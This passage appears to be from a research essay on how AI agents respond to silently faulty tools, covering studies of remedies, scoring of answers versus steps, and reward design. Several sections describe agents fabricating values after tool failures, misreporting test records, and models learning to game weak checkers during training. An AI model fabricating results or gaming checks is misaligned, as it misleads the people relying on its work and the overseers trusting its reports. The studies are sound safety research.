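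An agent can also express doubt without acting on it. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it hedged more in its first step. In these failures, it sounded unsure but still followed the misleading evidence.

Yang and colleagues also applied a simple statistical classifier to the internal activity of three models just after the code executor replied. It could distinguish corrupted results from sound ones almost perfectly. The models therefore contained information related to the fault, but this doesn't show that they could use it as a reason. Engel's definitions require a reason that the believer can access, and a pattern that only researchers can extract may not qualify. When the researchers changed this activity directly, the models generally adopted fewer wrong numbers, but their accuracy improved only slightly. So the activity affects what a model does,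 but it may not amount to a recognized reason for doubt.

The best evidence about an agent's reasons comes from changing one of them. If an agent writes that it trusts a result because two sources agree, researchers can make the sources disagree and run the task again. If its answer and confidence stay the same, the agreement probably wasn't its real reason.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to tell agents to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models: compare tool results with prior knowledge, verify conflicting results with more tool calls, or disclose conflicts to the user. The table shows how these instructions, and a label marking results as low-reliability, performed for web search.

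| Remedy | Wrong results adopted | Accuracy with sound results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| "Low" reliability label | 70.3% | Not reported |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption of wrong results the most, but it also made the models doubt sound results. Even if every wrong result they avoided had led to a correct answer, the instruction would have improved overall accuracy only if at least about 30% of the search results were wrong. The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy in this way, although extra tool calls take time and money. It reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code executor.

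A reliability label helps only if whoever attaches it knows that the source is unreliable. In a silent failure, the provider often doesn't know and might label the results "High". The models adopted 74.9% of the wrong results labeled "High", almost the same share as with no label.

Other experiments found mixed results from instructions. Kraishan told two models to check whether each result was what they expected, and this made no measurable difference. In ToolMaze, a prompt warning about tool failures raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 7% to 43% on tasks with a temporary silent fault, but did not help MiniMax-M2.7. The effect seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on whether it has to watch for faults while carrying out a long plan. Sun and colleagues' warning may have worked well because their models had only one result to examine.

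Instructions seem to help more when they say how to handle a specific problem. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents whose tools had failed to return a needed value. In 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value or invented a reason for withholding one. Adding one sentence that named a way to report failure cut the rate to roughly a tenth. An agent can follow such an instruction when it can see that a value is missing, but a plausible wrong value gives it no sign that the tool has failed.

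Yang and colleagues also tried training three models to resist wrong search results. Training on examples of good behaviour made all three less accurate when the results were sound and didn't reliably reduce adoption of wrong results. Training them to prefer responses that resisted the wrong result over responses that adopted it reduced adoption in all three, but by at most 4.7 percentage points. The model with that largest reduction also lost 1.7 points of accuracy with sound results.

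Another approach is to check results automatically before the agent relies on them. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built a program that learns rules from normal runs, such as that prices are always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program adds a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, these notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models, but they didn't help without the list of other tools.

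The program is much less effective against faults it wasn't built for. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested it on faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the program's rules. It caught about 46% of them overall, but only 22% of those that consisted of plausible but wrong text, and the agents completed no more tasks than before. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, it made five tasks succeed and five others fail.

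Agents could also write their own checks, but they aren't yet very good at it. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents, including ones using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, wrote tests from descriptions of what software should do. None wrote tests that matched the description for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Some tests were stricter than the description and so rejected correct software.

Keeping a doubtful result from an agent may be easier than getting the agent to discount it. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) told a model that a detector had not found an object the model could see in a picture. The model's probability that the object was there fell from 99% to 14%. An instruction to distrust tools that contradict what it sees raised this only to 46%. They then built a filter that decides before each tool call whether the call is worth making. This cut the agents' running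 costs by about a third and kept their average accuracy about the same. But the filter decides without seeing the result, so it can't detect a fault in a tool that is normally worth using.

Zhang and colleagues also found that rejecting a bad result helps only if the agent has something better to rely on. They had agents repeat each search and reject inconsistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, this caught nearly all the misleading results but improved the answers only modestly, because the model often couldn't answer correctly without the search. An agent in that position should report that it has no reliable answer, and whether it learns to do so depends on how people score it.

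### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Evaluators can score an agent's final answer, the steps that led to it, or both. The table shows how many of the accepted programs are correct for the careful agent, which follows its checker, and for the careless one, which accepts programs because it likes their names.

| Agent | Working checker | Broken checker |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97.9% | 70% |
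| Careless | 70% | 70% |

Once the checker breaks, the careful agent scores no better than the careless one on its answers. Its steps score as well with a broken checker as with a working one, at least until it has a reason to doubt the checker. An engineer needs the answer score to decide whether to release the programs and the step score to decide which agent to keep.

A right answer can come with bad steps even when nothing is broken. Gao had two models read records of software tests and report what the records showed. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the records supported. Similarly, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that about two-thirds of the runs in which an agent carried a corrupted value forward still passed.

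A wrong answer doesn't show which step went wrong. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents used a chemistry simulator that produces very long reports. When they got a shortened report, they computed the correct value about as often as with the full one but gave it as their answer less often. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might have blamed the simulator. The researchers discovered this pattern only by checking each step and re-running all 11,007 of the agents' simulations.

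The main drawback of scoring an agent's steps is that judges disagree about them. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two AI judges labelled how agents behaved after a tool failed. Their agreement was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with the truth. Judges can agree more about specific actions, such as whether the agent repeated a search, than about whether its reasoning was good. But an agent can repeat a search and then ignore the result, so the judges also need to see what it did next.

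### What different scoring rules teach

During training, a score also shapes how a model behaves later. Suppose a model earns one point each time the working checker passes one of its programs. If 70% of its honest programs are correct, it averages 0.701 points per program. A trick that got any program past the checker would earn a full point each time, even if none worked. Training would therefore favour the trick once the model had found it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) gives the same warning about systems that repair or improve themselves, which will learn to satisfy a weak test instead of doing what the test was for.

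This can happen without any dishonesty from the model. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), an automatic test typed into a web page before the page was ready, so the text was lost. Real users wouldn't type that early, but the agent treated the test's behavior as a requirement and built the page to pass the test. In another case, a run that followed the rules had a lower pass rate than one that broke them. If the agent had been trained with those pass rates as rewards, it would have learned to break the rules.

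A faulty checker doesn't always teach a model to exploit it. If its mistakes are random, correct programs still get higher rewards on average than faulty ones, so training still favours them. The effect of a checker that passes everything depends on the training method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has a model give several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If they all pass, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the checker. But if the model also loses points for taking longer, it will learn to skip the work. A method that reinforced every rewarded answer would strengthen whatever the model was already doing, as in the earlier example of an evaluator that was faulty throughout training.

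Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train three models with a search tool that sometimes gave wrong results. An accurate grader rewarded correct final answers. The models' accuracy hardly changed when the search results were correct, but two of the three adopted wrong results more often after training.

One possible reason is that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to trust a tool whenever the tool is right more often than the model's own memory. Suppose the model's memory is right 55% of the time and nothing distinguishes wrong search results from correct ones. If 10% of the results in training are wrong, the model does best by always following the search. If 60% are wrong, it does best by always ignoring the search, and it would then do badly with a search engine that works. The model can learn to tell when to trust the search only if its training includes recognizable signs of trouble.

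| What earns the reward | What it teaches | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that passes the checker | Doing whatever passes | The checker has a flaw that the model can exploit |
| An answer that is really correct | Trusting tools when that usually pays in training | Tools fail more or less often in use than in training |
| Reasoning that sounds careful | Writing reasoning that sounds careful | The reasoning doesn't affect what the model does |
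| Checking a tool when there is a sign of trouble | Responding to signs of trouble | The judge misses signs, or rewards needless checks |

The third rule is risky because models already express doubts that they don't act on, and rewarding the doubts could make this more common. The fourth comes closest to what personal justification requires. Trainers can apply it by breaking tools deliberately, since they then know which results were wrong and what signs of failure the agent had. They should also include plenty of working tools, so that the agent doesn't learn to flag every result.

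The score for admitting uncertainty also matters. Suppose an agent earns one point for accepting a correct program, loses L points for accepting a faulty one and gets nothing for withholding judgement. It should accept a program only if it is more than L/(1 + L) confident that the program is correct. If L is 19, the threshold is 95%, and an agent that trusts the broken checker loses an average of 5 points per program, so it does much better to find the fault and withhold judgement. If L is zero, the agent earns an average of 0.7 points per program by trusting the broken checker and nothing by withholding judgement, so it learns to keep accepting programs even after discovering the fault.
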